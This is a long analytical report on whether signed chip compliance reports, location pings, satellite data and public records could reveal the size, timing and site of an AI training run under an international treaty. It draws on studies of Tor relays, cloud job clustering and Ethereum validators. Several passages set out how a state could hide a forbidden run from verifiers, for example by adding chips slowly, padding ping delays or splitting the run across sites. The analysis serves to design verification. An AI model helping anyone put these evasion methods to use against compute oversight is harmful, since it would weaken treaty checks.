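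An observer who doesn't know the number format could be wrong by another factor of two, because H100s are typically twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If a chip trains a model and serves users at the same time, current tools can't measure how much of its capacity each task uses, according to Erben and colleagues, so the observer would probably count all of it as training.

The verifier can also use the formula in reverse to work out how many chips a forbidden run would need. Shavit calculated the minimum as H/(aT), where H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, and T is the number of days. If a treaty banned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a 90-day violation would need at least 12,900 H100s at full utilisation, or about 32,000 at 40% utilisation. Both numbers are well above the 7,100 that the observer in the example can detect.

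A run stretched over a year would need about 7,900 chips at 40% utilisation. Its start would then cause 79 extra changes, not far above the threshold of 71, and a 15% gain in efficiency would bring the number below the threshold. A violator willing to wait nine more months for its model could therefore hide the start. Erben and colleagues report that the most advanced runs usually last two to four months and that experts think runs of more than a year are unlikely.

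### When chips share a cause

The low error rates above depend on chips changing independently, and often they don't. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyses GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer and allows for correlation from both the physical layout of the cabinets and the network. The network matters because the scheduler gives each job a mostly unbroken block of connected chips. Reflection AI had several power problems that made its entire fleet unusable, and in a later run a single fault took down several racks of 72 chips.

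Suppose the unrelated changes in the example came in whole racks of 72 chips. The average would still be 200 an hour, but the changes would come from about three racks instead of 200 separate chips, which would raise the standard deviation from 14 to about 120. An hour with 700 changes would happen by chance about five times a year, so the start of the run would no longer be obvious. If the run's own visible changes also came in whole racks, the error in its estimated size would grow from 2,600 chips to about 22,000.

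Most faults are smaller than that. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a finding that 91% of GPU failures affect a single GPU, while 5% are errors in the links between GPUs, and these errors can spread. But a few large events are enough to cause most of the variation. If one event in 20 affected a whole rack and the rest affected single chips, the standard deviation would still be about 107.

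An observer who knows which chips share a rack can correct for much of this by counting racks instead of chips. If unrelated faults hit whole racks but the start of the run shows up on scattered chips, about 360 racks would have at least one change in the starting hour, compared with three in a normal hour. The correction fails if the start also shows up only in whole racks, because about seven extra racks would then change, and an hour with unusually many faults could look the same.

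Unrelated changes may also be more common at certain times. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that some Internet providers had more joint failures around midnight on weekdays, when maintenance is common. If chip operators have similar habits, the observer should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. Measuring the variation from past reports would also be safer than calculating it from p, if the observer has enough reports to include the rare large events.

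Common causes can also create false groups. If all unrelated changes came in whole racks, about one rack in six outside the run would have at least four changes in 90 days, and its 72 chips would appear to be a group. The observer could recognise such groups by their size. Events that affect the whole fleet are more disruptive because each one adds a shared change to every pair of chips. Four firmware updates or power cuts in 90 days would link all 20 billion pairs, and the observer would see one group of 200,000 chips. Ignoring any hour in which nearly every chip changes would prevent this and discard almost no information about which chips belong to the run.

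### Several runs at once

A large fleet will usually have more than one job running. The training platform that Jiang and colleagues studied hosts hundreds at a time. If runs start in different hours, each produces its own jump, which the observer can measure separately. If they start together, perhaps because a data centre has just reopened after maintenance, their surpluses add up. Five runs of 10,000 chips each would cause the same 500 extra changes as one run of 50,000. Under a treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, five lawful runs of about 3 × 10²⁵ each would look like one unlawful run of 1.6 × 10²⁶.

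Shared interruptions could clear this up, because separate runs crash at different times. But hourly reports can make interruptions at different times look simultaneous. If the example fleet had a second run of 50,000 chips with 400 interruptions of its own, both runs would by chance have an interruption in the same hour about 74 times in 90 days. A chip from one run would share about 0.8 changes on average with a chip from the other, and 1% of such pairs, or about 25 million, would reach the cut-off of four. A method that merges all connected chips into one cluster, like Heidemann and colleagues', would treat the two runs as one run of 100,000 chips.

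The observer could still separate them by how densely the chips are linked, since 57% of pairs within each run would have a link, compared with 1% of pairs across the two. It would also help if each report gave the minute of the change, because the two runs would then coincide about once in 90 days instead of 74 times, and the false links between them would almost disappear.

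## Have hidden groups been found from signals like these?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on real or simulated treaty verdicts. The closest work on AI chips, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), detects hidden training with a power meter instead of reports. But researchers have looked for hidden groups of machines in other large systems, using records that partly resemble verdicts.

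### Relays that come and go together

The closest match is Tor, a network of volunteer computers called relays that pass Internet traffic along so that nobody can trace it to the user. Tor is only safe if many different people own the relays, because someone who secretly runs a large share of them can work out who is visiting which site. Every hour, a few trusted servers publish a list of the relays that are online, which numbered about 7,000 in early 2016. The archived lists give each relay's identity and the hours when it was online. A verifier would have much the same information if it recorded which chips had reported.

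In *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network*, Winter, Ensafi and colleagues (2016) searched 72,061 of these lists for relays under hidden common control. One of their methods measures the share of relays that have joined or left since the previous hour. The Tor Project already had a simpler version, effectively a Shewhart chart, which raised an alarm whenever 50 or more new relays appeared in an hour. The median is six new relays an hour. Winter and colleagues applied the simpler version to nine years of data and got 47 alarms, all of which seemed to point to real events.

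A second method finds which relays belong together. It turns a month of each relay's online history into a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per hour, and calculates the correlation r between every pair of strings. The value of r is 1 if two relays are always online at the same times and −1 if one is online exactly when the other is offline. The software uses 1 − r as a distance to place similar relays side by side in a picture, and it colours neighbours with identical histories red so that a person can look for red blocks.

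These two methods could find 11 of the 20 groups that the paper describes. The largest had 4,615 relays, which somebody started in Google's cloud in December 2014, and the smallest had 55, less than 1% of the network. The pictures also showed about 100 relays that were online for nine hours a day and offline for fifteen, month after month. The researchers had no list of suspects, so they discovered the groups from timing.

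Hidden groups are easier to find in Tor than they would be in chip verdicts. When an operator switches on 100 relays, all 100 appear in the next list, so q, the chance that a member visibly changes, is close to 1. Chips in a training run might well be on before it starts and after it ends, so the Tor result applies to them only if the verdict includes a label that changes with the chip's work.

The methods worked worst against the most harmful operators. Seven of the 20 groups tampered with users' traffic, in most cases probably to steal bitcoin, and timing could reveal only one of them. Winter and colleagues caught the rest by sending test traffic through the relays. This was partly because the groups were small, with at most 71 relays each. One operator also started with two relays in May 2014, gradually added others until January 2015, and gave them few settings in common. A state with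 a forbidden training run could add its chips just as slowly. A state with a lawful run has less reason to accept a slow start, so the reports might reveal the lawful run and miss the forbidden one.

Some of the patterns had innocent causes. In April 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, the Tor Project blocked relays that had not replaced their keys. Most of the roughly 1,700 rejected relays dropped out together and formed a large red block, although only the deadline connected them. A firmware deadline could produce the same pattern among unrelated chips.

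The error rates are unknown, because nobody has a complete list of Tor's hidden groups to check against. At an alarm threshold the researchers considered practical, the first method would have raised 181 alarms in 2015, about one every two days, and a person would have had to investigate each one. The researchers also couldn't work out what several of the groups were for, and a verifier could have the same problem.

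### Records that name both ends

Records of network traffic allow much more precise grouping. Jiang and colleagues built the LLMPrism system for a training platform whose operators know which machines each customer rents but not which jobs run on them. The platform's network switches record the sender, receiver, start time and size of every data flow.

LLMPrism first puts every GPU in its own group. It then merges the groups of any two GPUs that a record shows exchanging traffic, which works because GPUs in different jobs don't exchange data. Traffic inside a server never reaches a switch, so a single job is still split into several groups. LLMPrism then joins the groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

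Next, LLMPrism looks for the steps of the training run. When chips pass partial results down a pipeline, the flows between a given pair of chips are all the same size. The gradient exchange at the end of each step is much larger and splits into flows of several sizes. LLMPrism uses this difference to pick out the gradient exchanges. The gaps between their flows are short within a step and long between steps, so a change-point method can find the boundaries.

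LLMPrism used one minute of records to identify 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed the grouping with the people running the jobs. In a separate test, its reconstructed timeline of a 1,024-GPU job was within 0.3% of the job's own logs.

A verifier reading verdicts couldn't repeat this. A single flow record is enough to link two chips because it identifies both ends of an exchange, but a verdict identifies only the chip that sent it, so the verifier would have to infer every link from repeated coincidences in timing. Of the flexHEG options, only the one where guarantee processors request permission from an outside authority to connect would produce records that identify both ends. Weekly reports would also be too infrequent to show step boundaries.

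An earlier study, *Prism* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), tested how well grouping works without such links. The researchers collected data on 3,062 virtual machines in Huawei's cloud and worked with the teams that owned them to label each machine with one of 397 functions, such as the database of a particular application. Their method makes rough groups from traffic records, then compares how the machines in each group use their processors, networks and disks, measured every five minutes. Two machines with the same pattern still match if one lags slightly behind the other.

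Liu and colleagues tested the method in two regions, with and without each kind of data, and scored the results with the V-measure, which runs from 0 to 1. A high score means that each group contains only one function and that each function ends up in only one group.

| Data used | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and usage | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Usage only | 0.907 | 0.904 |
| Traffic only | 0.615 | 0.622 |

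*CloudCluster* (Pang, Panda and colleagues, 2022), which also relies on traffic, scored below 0.5 in both regions. Traffic is less informative for cloud machines than for the GPUs in LLMPrism, because cloud machines with quite different functions contact the same gateways and login servers, whereas GPUs in a training job communicate only with each other.

So an observer can group machines fairly well from their behaviour over time, with no record of who talks to whom. This is the most relevant evidence for verdicts, but Liu and colleagues had far richer data, with about 3,600 continuous measurements per machine. Ninety days of weekly verdicts would give about 13 labels per chip, most of them identical. They also chose the machines with the most traffic, which may have had unusually clear patterns, and they didn't test how far the score would fall with coarser data.

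Once Huawei's engineers had identified the groups, they could see events that did not show up in the regional figures. In one case, the number of lost data packets jumped in two groups, one for machine learning and one for storage, but barely changed for the region as a whole.

### Validators that miss their votes together

Ethereum, a large public blockchain, produces signed statements that look much more like verdicts. Its validators are accounts that put down a deposit and vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. Each vote is a signed message called an attestation. *Unveiling Ethereum's Hidden Centralization Incentives* (2023) explains that the protocol divides time into epochs of 32 slots and spreads the validators across the slots. Every validator is due to vote once per 6.4-minute epoch, and anyone can look up which ones did not vote.

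*Exploring Correlation Patterns in the Ethereum Validator Network* (Brown and Bautista-Gomez, 2024) reports more than 916,000 validators on roughly 5,000 to 6,000 computers in early 2024. That is an average of at least 150 per computer. The computers don't broadcast which validators they run, although researchers can trace some validators to Internet addresses. If a computer fails, all its validators should miss their votes in the same epoch.

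In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* (2024), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin tested whether validators run by the same operator tend to fail together. He combined voting records with a public list that assigns validators to known operators, such as the exchange Coinbase. He then counted joint failures, meaning pairs of validators with the same operator that were due to vote in the same slot and both failed. If four of an operator's validators fail in one slot, that counts as six joint failures, one for each pair.

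Buterin counted one-off failures, where the validator had voted correctly in the previous epoch, separately from continuing ones. He compared both counts with three estimates of how many joint failures there would have been if the operator made no difference. The figures below are in millions, and the last row uses a slightly smaller dataset.

| Basis of the estimate | One-off, expected | One-off, actual | Continuing, expected | Continuing, actual |
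|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the same slot | 8.6 | 15.5 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Failure rate over the whole period | 0.9 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Random validators with similar failure rates | 8.4 | 14.9 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

The first two estimates for one-off failures differ by a factor of nine because all validators are more likely to fail in some slots, for instance when a block arrives late. For example, if 1% of validators fail in 99 slots out of 100 and 40% fail in the hundredth, the chance that two unrelated validators both fail is 0.01% in a normal slot and 16% in the bad one, for an average of 0.17%. Squaring the overall failure rate of 1.39% gives 0.019%, which is about nine times too low.

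The estimate of 8.6 million is therefore the fairer of the two. It may be too high, because the failure rate in a slot includes the operator's own failures, so a big operator's outage raises the expected number as well as the actual one. The third estimate also allows for some operators being more reliable than others. Compared with that estimate, validators with the same operator had one-off failures together about 1.8 times as often as comparable validators with different operators, and continuing failures together only 7% more often.

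This is a much weaker signal than the one in the chip example, where two chips in the run shared 2,000 times as many changes as two chips outside it. That example assumed unrelated changes were independent, which Ethereum's bad slots violate. The list of operators is also coarse. Lido, one of the largest, spreads its validators over many separate companies, so most pairs of Lido validators probably share no equipment. Even so, more than half of the one-off joint failures would have happened without a common operator. A verifier would learn little from seeing two chips change together once.

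Wahrstätter, another Ethereum researcher, followed this up with more data in *Analysis on "Correlated Attestation Penalties"* (2024), which covers about 9.3 billion observations over more than 40 days. Buterin had proposed raising a validator's penalty for a missed vote, up to four times the normal amount, if unusually many others failed in the same slot. The rule does not depend on who runs the validators. Wahrstätter calculated what each operator would have paid under it. Large operators would have paid more than under the existing rules and small ones less, as one would expect if a large operator's validators tend to fail together.

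Critics replied that the effect was too small to matter and that Lido would have been among the hardest hit, despite its many independent companies. Wahrstätter suggested that a few of those companies might account for the result, but the analysis did not break Lido down by company. The software that validators run posed a similar problem. If a large operator goes offline because of a network fault, the program it uses looks unreliable even if it works properly. A verifier could similarly misattribute a failure among chips that share a firmware version, a building and a training run.

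Both tests started with known operators and checked whether their validators failed together, so neither discovered a hidden group. Researchers identify operators from other evidence. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023), for instance, uses deposit addresses, fee-collection addresses, and public labels. No one seems to have published an attempt to identify operators from missed votes alone. The tests are closer to a simpler task that a verifier might have, checking whether the chips at one known site change status together.

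When an observer can see that many validators have failed but not which ones belong together, unconnected validators can be penalized too. Under the revised penalty proposed in a 2026 reply to Buterin's post, an unconnected validator that happened to be offline for six hours during an outage affecting 40% of the network would lose about $55.

### How verdicts compare

Of these cases, Tor is probably the best guide to what a verifier could do, because the observers found groups they didn't already know about using only identities, times and a simple status. The table compares the data each observer had.

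| Study | What the observer saw | How often | Groups discovered? | How verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and colleagues | Which relays were online | Every hour | Yes, 11 of the 20 described | Chips may stay online throughout, so a label would have to change |
| Jiang and colleagues | Sender, receiver, time and size of each data flow | Continuously | Yes, 19 jobs | A verdict names only one chip |
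| Liu and colleagues | Processor, network and disk use, with or without traffic records | Every 5 minutes | Yes, with a score of about 0.9 from usage alone | A verdict gives a label instead of detailed measurements |
| Buterin and Wahrstätter | Which validators missed a signed vote | Every 6.4 minutes | No, the operators were already known | Reports would be rarer, and the verifier might not know the groups |

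All four kinds of record were more frequent than weekly verdicts. The Tor Project removed the group of 4,615 relays after only about ten hours, and another group, of 58 relays, appeared in just one hourly list. A weekly list would probably have missed both. A 90-day training run would span a dozen or more weekly reports, so infrequent reporting would do much less to hide it.

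## Can the reports show where a run is taking place?

A verdict identifies a chip and a time but not a place. The verifier could probably still locate a large run, because the treaty would need other records that list chips' locations, such as the register that inspectors use. An observer who has worked out which chips belong to a run can look up a few of them in that register.

Keeping the register closed and opening only the entries for chips that inspectors pick would do little to hide a run's location. In the example fleet, 50,000 of the 200,000 chips are in the run, so ten chips picked at random would include at least one of them 94% of the time. If the whole run is at one site, that chip's entry gives the location. Inspectors need a chip's address to visit it, so the state would instead have to hide which chips belong to the run.

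A register can also be out of date or false. Location verification is a way to check it from a distance.

### How a ping limits the distance

In the most widely discussed method, a "landmark" server at a known place sends a message, or ping, to the chip. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

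A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel there and back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A reply that takes 5 milliseconds puts the chip at most about 500 km away. It could be much closer, because cables take detours and queues delay messages. A very cautious verifier would allow 750 km, because the signal could travel by radio, at about 300 km per millisecond.

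A circle with a radius of 500 km covers about 785,000 km², which is larger than France. If a second landmark 900 km from the first also gets its reply in 5 ms, the chip must be where the two circles overlap. The overlap covers about 29,000 km², slightly less than Belgium.

Location verification is usually accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), a figure it attributes to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

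An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so they can make a chip look further away but, with two exceptions, not closer. First, IAPS warns that a private cable without the usual congestion can be faster than a verifier expects if the verifier bases its estimates on ordinary Internet speeds. Second, someone could extract the chip's key and use it on a device near the landmark. To prevent this, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype recognised GPUs it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Such a fingerprint would presumably be hard to change, so a state could not disguise its chips by giving them new keys every week.

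### Why many chips reveal more than one

Supporters argue that pings are coarse enough to protect privacy. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that a ping would reveal "not even where exactly the chip is". He is right about a single chip, which even at the best accuracy could be in any building with a server room within an area of about 3,200 km².

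But 50,000 chips fit only in a large data centre, and lists of large data centres are public. Suppose a country of 1 million km² has 40 sites big enough for the run, or one per 25,000 km². An area of 3,200 km² around the right site would then contain an average of only 0.13 other candidates, so the observer would usually be left with a single site. Real data centres tend to cluster, so the area around a site in a busy district would contain more candidates, and the run would be harder to locate.

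The observer also has to know that the chips are together. Chips in one building have nearly the same delay to each landmark, send their replies through the same routers, and lose their connection at the same moments. The observer can use the delays to five or six landmarks to recognize chips at the same site, even if the observer can't yet locate it.

Whether more chips also make the position more accurate depends on the type of error. Queues inside the building and small differences in response time vary from chip to chip, and these independent errors largely cancel out in an average. A cable detour between the site and the landmark delays every chip's reply equally, and averaging can't remove it. If σ_s is the typical size of the shared error, σ_e that of the independent error, and n the number of chips, the error of the average is:

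√(σ_s² + σ_e²/n)

The table assumes an independent error of 2 ms, and the last column adds a shared error of 1 ms. One millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 100 km.

| Chips averaged | Independent error only | Independent and shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 km | 224 km |
| 10 | 63 km | 118 km |
| 100 | 20 km | 102 km |
| 50,000 | 0.9 km | 100 km |

After the first hundred chips, the rest add almost nothing to the estimate of where the run is taking place. The observer would do better to use the shortest reply delays than the average, because a queue can only make a reply slower. Even the shortest delays still include the extra time added by an indirect network route.

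An observer could correct for the detour by renting a machine at each listed data centre and measuring its delay to the same landmarks. Traffic from a rented machine in the right building would take most of the same detours as traffic from the run's chips, so the shared error would mostly cancel out when the delays are compared. The remaining error would probably be more than the table's 0.9 km, since two companies in one building may use different network providers, but it could be small enough to tell neighbouring sites apart.

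The difference between the two types of error also matters for a state that wants to hide its sites. If it added a random delay to each reply, the observer could wait for the replies with the shortest delays. It would do better to hold back every reply until the round-trip time reached, say, 15 ms, so that all sites within range of the landmark looked the same. The verifier could still confirm that the chips were within 1,500 km of the landmark, which might be enough to show that nobody had moved them to another continent, but it could no longer detect a move from a registered site to a secret one 300 km away. AI Frontiers notes that slowed replies produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, so the treaty would have to permit the delays explicitly.

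### Tracing validators to their machines

Researchers have located the senders of signed reports on a real network without using pings. In *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024) traced Ethereum validators' votes to the Internet addresses of the machines that sent them.

To reduce traffic, Ethereum divides its votes among 64 channels and randomly assigns each validator to a channel in every epoch. By default, a machine permanently forwards other machines' votes on only two of these channels, so a vote it sends on any of the other 62 probably comes from one of its own validators. The researchers assigned a validator to a machine only if at least about 87% of the validator's votes they received from that machine arrived outside its two regular channels. They also had to receive at least a tenth of the votes they would expect from that validator, and two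 further conditions had to be met.

Heimbach and colleagues ran four listening machines for three days in May 2024, in Virginia, Frankfurt, Seoul and Zurich, at a cost of about $100 per machine per day. They stayed connected to 4,372 other machines for long enough to analyse, and the method found validators on 52% of those. It located 161,057 validators, more than 15% of the network, not counting 17 machines that seemed to be relaying votes for others.

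No complete list exists to check the results against, so the researchers compared results from different listening points. More than one listening point had traced 794 of the machines. For 96% of those, all the listening points that traced the machine found exactly the same set of validators.

The researchers then used the Internet addresses to identify countries and hosting companies. A third of the traced machines were in the United States, but the Netherlands had the most validators, with about 13%. About 90% of the validators ran at cloud companies, including 19% at Amazon. One machine ran more than 19,000 validators. The locations where the researchers listened somewhat biased the results, since their Virginia machine traced more machines in the United States and their Zurich machine traced more in most European countries.

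The study located machines entirely from their addresses. It didn't use the delay of votes or the pattern of missed votes, so it doesn't show that timing alone can locate a machine. It does show that chips risk revealing their locations if they send verdicts straight to the verifier. An owner who relays the verdicts, as in the flexHEG design, could send them all from one office and hide each site's address. Relaying wouldn't help the owner cheat, because every verdict would still carry its chip's signature.

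### Fleet software and power cuts

Commercial software already combines location with information about how chips are working. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses server measurements and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

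Nvidia's software also lets operators view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of machines at the same physical or cloud location. An observer with access to these labels would not need to calculate locations from delays. The zone records are part of a company's customer service rather than a treaty, but a spy who stole both them and the compliance reports could match the run's chips to their zones.

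Power cuts can reveal a run's site without location data. Suppose the run's chips all stop reporting in the same hour, and each of the 40 candidate sites has three publicly reported power cuts a year. The chance that a given wrong site had a cut in that hour is 3 in 8,760. The expected number of false matches among the 39 wrong sites is therefore about 0.013, so one outage would usually be enough to identify the right site.

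Weekly reports that recorded restarts would make it harder to locate a run by its power cuts, but would not prevent it. About two wrong sites would also have had a power cut in the same week. After a second power cut, the expected number of wrong sites that matched both times would fall to 0.13. This calculation assumes that power cuts at different sites are independent, but a regional blackout can hit several at once. Backup generators would also keep many local cuts from showing up in the reports.

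### Runs at more than one site

If a run uses several sites, the observer has to separate them before estimating any positions. If half the chips are 200 km from a landmark and half are 800 km away in the same direction, their average position is 500 km away, where there may be no data center. Sorting the chips by their delays to several landmarks would avoid this mistake and let the observer count the chips at each site. If chips at all the sites changed status together, that would suggest they were working on the same run.

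IAPS suggests that regulators could use location checks to look for large clusters, which might be training AI models, and to roughly estimate a model's size. It mentions the reporting threshold in a since-revoked US executive order of October 2023, which covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That is about 100,000 H100s. A run on 150,000 H100s split equally among three sites would stay below the threshold at each site, so a verifier that looked only for clusters above the threshold would miss it.

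Spreading a run across several sites makes each site's role less clear, but it doesn't hide the sites. If the run uses a more loosely coupled training method, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, knowing where a site is also becomes less useful to a saboteur, because stopping one site doesn't necessarily stop the run.

### The Chip Security Act and the argument about privacy

In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent smuggling, mainly to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Pings are one of about four options for this mechanism, and periodic site audits are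 another.

Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add the bill and two other export measures to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Negotiations continued through November. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, this was the last approval needed. No final text seems to have appeared by 5 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

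The March version covers only chips outside the United States, so it would not help locate training runs inside the country. A treaty between rivals would presumably have to cover chips on both sides.

The chip industry's public objections have focused on feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers in complex installations and their location means little without that context.

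CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, finds that a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible method for tracking chips. The system would help to catch smugglers, and its cost would be manageable but not trivial. But CSET also finds significant shortcomings that limit the system's value, and thinks they have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government decides whether to impose one.

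Critics concerned about privacy compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware with a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location checks, unlike the Clipper Chip, don't give access to what people write. It adds that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. Sites with no outside connection could have audits instead of pings.

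The reply on the Clipper Chip is convincing, because a ping gives no access to the data on a chip. The argument about who holds the records is weaker. It may reassure a customer worried about routine government surveillance, but a state with a secret training run would also worry about the records being stolen and about what thousands of them show together. To show that location reporting is feasible, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that chips already transmit a lot of data on temperature and power use. Combined with locations, those readings could show which sites were busy.

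CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the government, run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. That organisation could hold the measured delays of every covered chip, so a rival would have to break into only one set of records to get them all. The organisation could reduce this risk by deleting the delays and storing only whether each chip had passed, but investigators would then have less evidence when a chip went missing.

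## How much of this could a rival learn by other means?

A rival can already find many of the world's large data centres and estimate how much computing power they hold, but it would have much more trouble finding out what the chips are doing in a given week. Location is therefore the least secret of the four facts that a state might guard, and a run's start date and duration are the most secret. Size falls in between, because outsiders can estimate the largest run a site could hold but not the size of the actual run.

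### Sites and capacity

In 2025, Epoch AI launched a public database of large AI data centres. By 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the share could be from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | When each building went up, and how much cooling equipment it has | Some designs, including Amazon's standard one, have no obvious outdoor cooling |
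| Air-quality permits | Number and power of the backup generators, and often the owner and floor plans | Plans change, and many local governments don't publish permits |
| Statements by companies and grid operators | Power capacity, new electricity demand and sometimes the number of chips | Companies choose what to disclose |
| Chip sales | Which chips a company probably owns, and how many | They don't show which building the chips are in |

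Cooling equipment indicates how much power a data center uses, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and converts this into the power available for computing. Dividing that power by what each chip and its share of the server need gives the number of chips. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, but some errors are larger. When it mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

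*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so the 50,000 chips in the example run would draw about 65 MW. If those chips filled their site, an estimate of the site's capacity accurate to within a factor of 1.4 would fall between 36,000 and 70,000 chips, whereas counting verdicts gave the size of the run to within about 5%.

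A 65 MW site could also escape notice, since Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centres below 100 MW. Electricity demand alone wouldn't identify it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and how much power they draw doesn't show which ones do AI work. A government with its own satellites would presumably miss fewer sites. It could also buy some of the analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells a model based partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

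These methods also work on a rival's territory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, with an estimated 170 MW of power for computing and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI judged that its buildings were running because it saw the coloured streaks that moving fans leave in satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers and, in one case, parked cars.

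A rival could use chip sales to estimate how many chips each company owns. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its chip-ownership estimates starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. A verifier could use such totals to check a register of chips, because a company that had bought far more chips than it registered would have to explain the difference.

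### Capacity is not use

A data centre on a public map may be training a model, serving users or standing half idle, and its use can change quickly. xAI built Colossus 1, a site in Memphis with over 220,000 GPUs, and used it to train its Grok models. In 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic would be able to use the whole site within a month, to provide more capacity for its subscribers. The change required no new building or cooling equipment, so a satellite image might have looked much the same before and after.

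Even while xAI was training at Colossus 1, the site's capacity would have been a poor guide to how much computation it did. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* cites an investment bank's report that the chips achieved only 11% of their potential, because three generations of chips had to wait for one another. An observer who assumed the usual 40% would have overestimated the computation by a factor of 3.6.

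Most research computing doesn't go into the final training run either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs that produced released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A rival who assumed that all of OpenAI's research computing went into its final runs would have overestimated the spending on them about tenfold.

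The companies that own chips may not be the ones using them, because developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* therefore gives separate figures for ownership and use. It estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most capacity together probably used less than half. The rental arrangements for a given site are often secret.

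Developers disclose some of this themselves. After the Colossus 1 deal, Elon Musk wrote in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, a newer site that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* calls the world's largest. From that post, a rival could learn where the company was training and roughly when it had moved there. The size of a run also often becomes public once the model is released. Denain and Wu could estimate the training compute of MiniMax and Z.ai partly because both companies publish most of their models. Secrecy about the size of a commercial run may therefore matter only in the months before release. A military model, or one that a company keeps for its own use, might never be published.

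### Dates

Satellite images can show roughly when a building started working. Epoch AI's images of Horinger suggested that Building 4 was not yet at full capacity on 5 March 2026 but was running on 12 May, 68 days later. For Building 5, the gap between the last image of unfinished work and the first sign of operation was 98 days, longer than the example run. A government could take images far more often, but a building that is already busy may look no different when a training run begins.

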